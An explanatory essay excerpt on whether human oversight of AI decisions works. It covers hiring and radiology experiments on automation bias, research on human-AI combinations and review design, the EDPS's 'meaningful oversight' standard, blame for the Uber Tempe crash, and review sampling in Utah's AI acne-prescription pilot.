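|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, and advice from either AI hardly helped. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants.

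The AI still influenced who was chosen. On their own, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared but the preference for Germans did not. With the generic AI, they discriminated against Italians. The effect on gender is less clear, because the conference paper reports that the generic AI also led them to discriminate against women, while the detailed results in the longer report describe only a reduction in discrimination against men.

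These professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but they didn't reject bad advice more often than good advice. Suppose an AI picks the better applicant in 900 of 1,000 pairs. An overseer who rejects 45% of both its right and wrong recommendations corrects 45 mistakes but reverses 405 correct choices, so wrong choices rise from 100 to 460.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said that in such decisions they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. That would help with the lack of feedback, but a bank can learn whether a borrower repays only if it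 makes the loan.

A University of Washington experiment found much more deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and chose three to interview. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race, and participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in the simulated AI's suggestions. The equal qualifications may explain some of the difference from the European results, because no choice among the four looked wrong. One of the remedies the researchers tried reduced the bias by 13%.

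Experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor advice from an algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

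### When overseers help

Human oversight sometimes improves decisions, so Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that oversight never does. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. In a case study of credit lending, the German research institute HIIG found that human judgement was indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. In both fields, as in targeting, staff may have information that the program lacks.

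*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps explain the mixed results. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than that when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for laws that require permanent oversight, because a reviewer who improves a weak system may add errors to a better one. Checking may still be worthwhile once an AI is better on average, though, because its rare mistakes may be much more harmful.

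The design of the review also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them answer before seeing the advice. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's answer did. Participants disliked the most effective versions most, so an employer that chose a review screen by asking its staff might well pick a less effective one.

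Human oversight also serves purposes other than catching errors. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to hear their explanation and take responsibility for the answer. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. But an employee who spends ten seconds on a file doesn't hear the applicant's explanation, so nominal review does little for dignity or accuracy.

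An appeal may serve these purposes better than a quick check of every decision. The applicant can point out a mistake and supply evidence that was never in the file. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms can remove posts automatically, but qualified staff must be involved in handling complaints. Reviewers then have fewer cases and better information. But appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal, and they come too late if the harm is irreversible.

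### A test based on results

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested a more demanding standard. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A review step that changes nothing would fail both tests, even if it were well documented.

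The EDPS also recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. This removes the advantage of adding a nominal human, since the bank in the earlier example would have to treat its quickly confirmed refusals as automated. However, the document does not interpret the law, so nobody has to follow it. It also doesn't specify how large an improvement must be or how to measure it.

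The EDPS uses an example from England to show why overseers need authority. In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change the algorithm. The government abandoned the grades within days because of public pressure, including student protests.

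### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who oversee a machine often bear the moral and legal responsibility for its failures, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

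A fatal crash in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to classify her correctly. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

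Experiments suggest that the public divides blame in a similar way. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, participants blamed the machine less than if it alone had made the same error.

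Making overseers responsible could make them more attentive, but it can also discourage them from disagreeing with the system. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to be right. An official who follows the recommendation can put some of the blame for a mistake on the software, while one who rejects it may have to take all the blame. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support could reduce this pressure if employers protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

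### Whether a human reassures the public

Some direct evidence suggests that human oversight makes automated decisions seem more legitimate. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin gave people short descriptions of public decisions and varied who made them, how important they were and how often they went wrong. Participants considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate when a human was involved, even when significant errors were likely. The effect was greatest for highly consequential decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care.

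This is close to what Green fears, since a human reviewer made error-prone systems more acceptable. It does not prove false reassurance, though, because participants may have valued a human's involvement for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to appeal to. They were also judging short hypothetical descriptions, and people who have actually lost benefits or been refused parole may care more about the result.

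### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah reduces human review in stages. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions afterwards, then checks only a weekly sample for later patients.

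The first stage is an approval gate, so it can stop a wrong prescription before a patient uses it. The later reviews can only limit harm that has already begun or reveal a fault that would affect other patients. All three stages also test whether the AI is safe enough to need less supervision, but 100 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If a share q of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n reviews include at least one error is

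1 − (1 − q)^n

If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a physician who reviews 100 cases has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of finding it at least once. The table's figures are correct only if the physician recognises every error.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of finding it in 100 reviews | Chance of finding it in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
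| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 reviews are therefore worth doing, because they are likely to expose a serious common fault. But if they find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If the physician recognises only half the errors, the chance of finding a one-in-1,000 error in the first 100 cases falls to about 5%. Even a physician who recognised every error would need about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding one that rare. With a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions, the pilot would reach that total almost two and a half years after the 500th patient. An update to the AI in the meantime could also make the earlier results a poor guide to the new version.

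Utah could learn more from the same number of patients by having the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. It could also plant wrong prescriptions among the real ones during the first stage, when the physician can still stop them.

The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments that patients apply to the skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects if a patient takes it during pregnancy. This restriction probably protects patients from the most dangerous mistakes better than the reviews do, because it applies from the first prescription and does not depend on a physician noticing a mistake.
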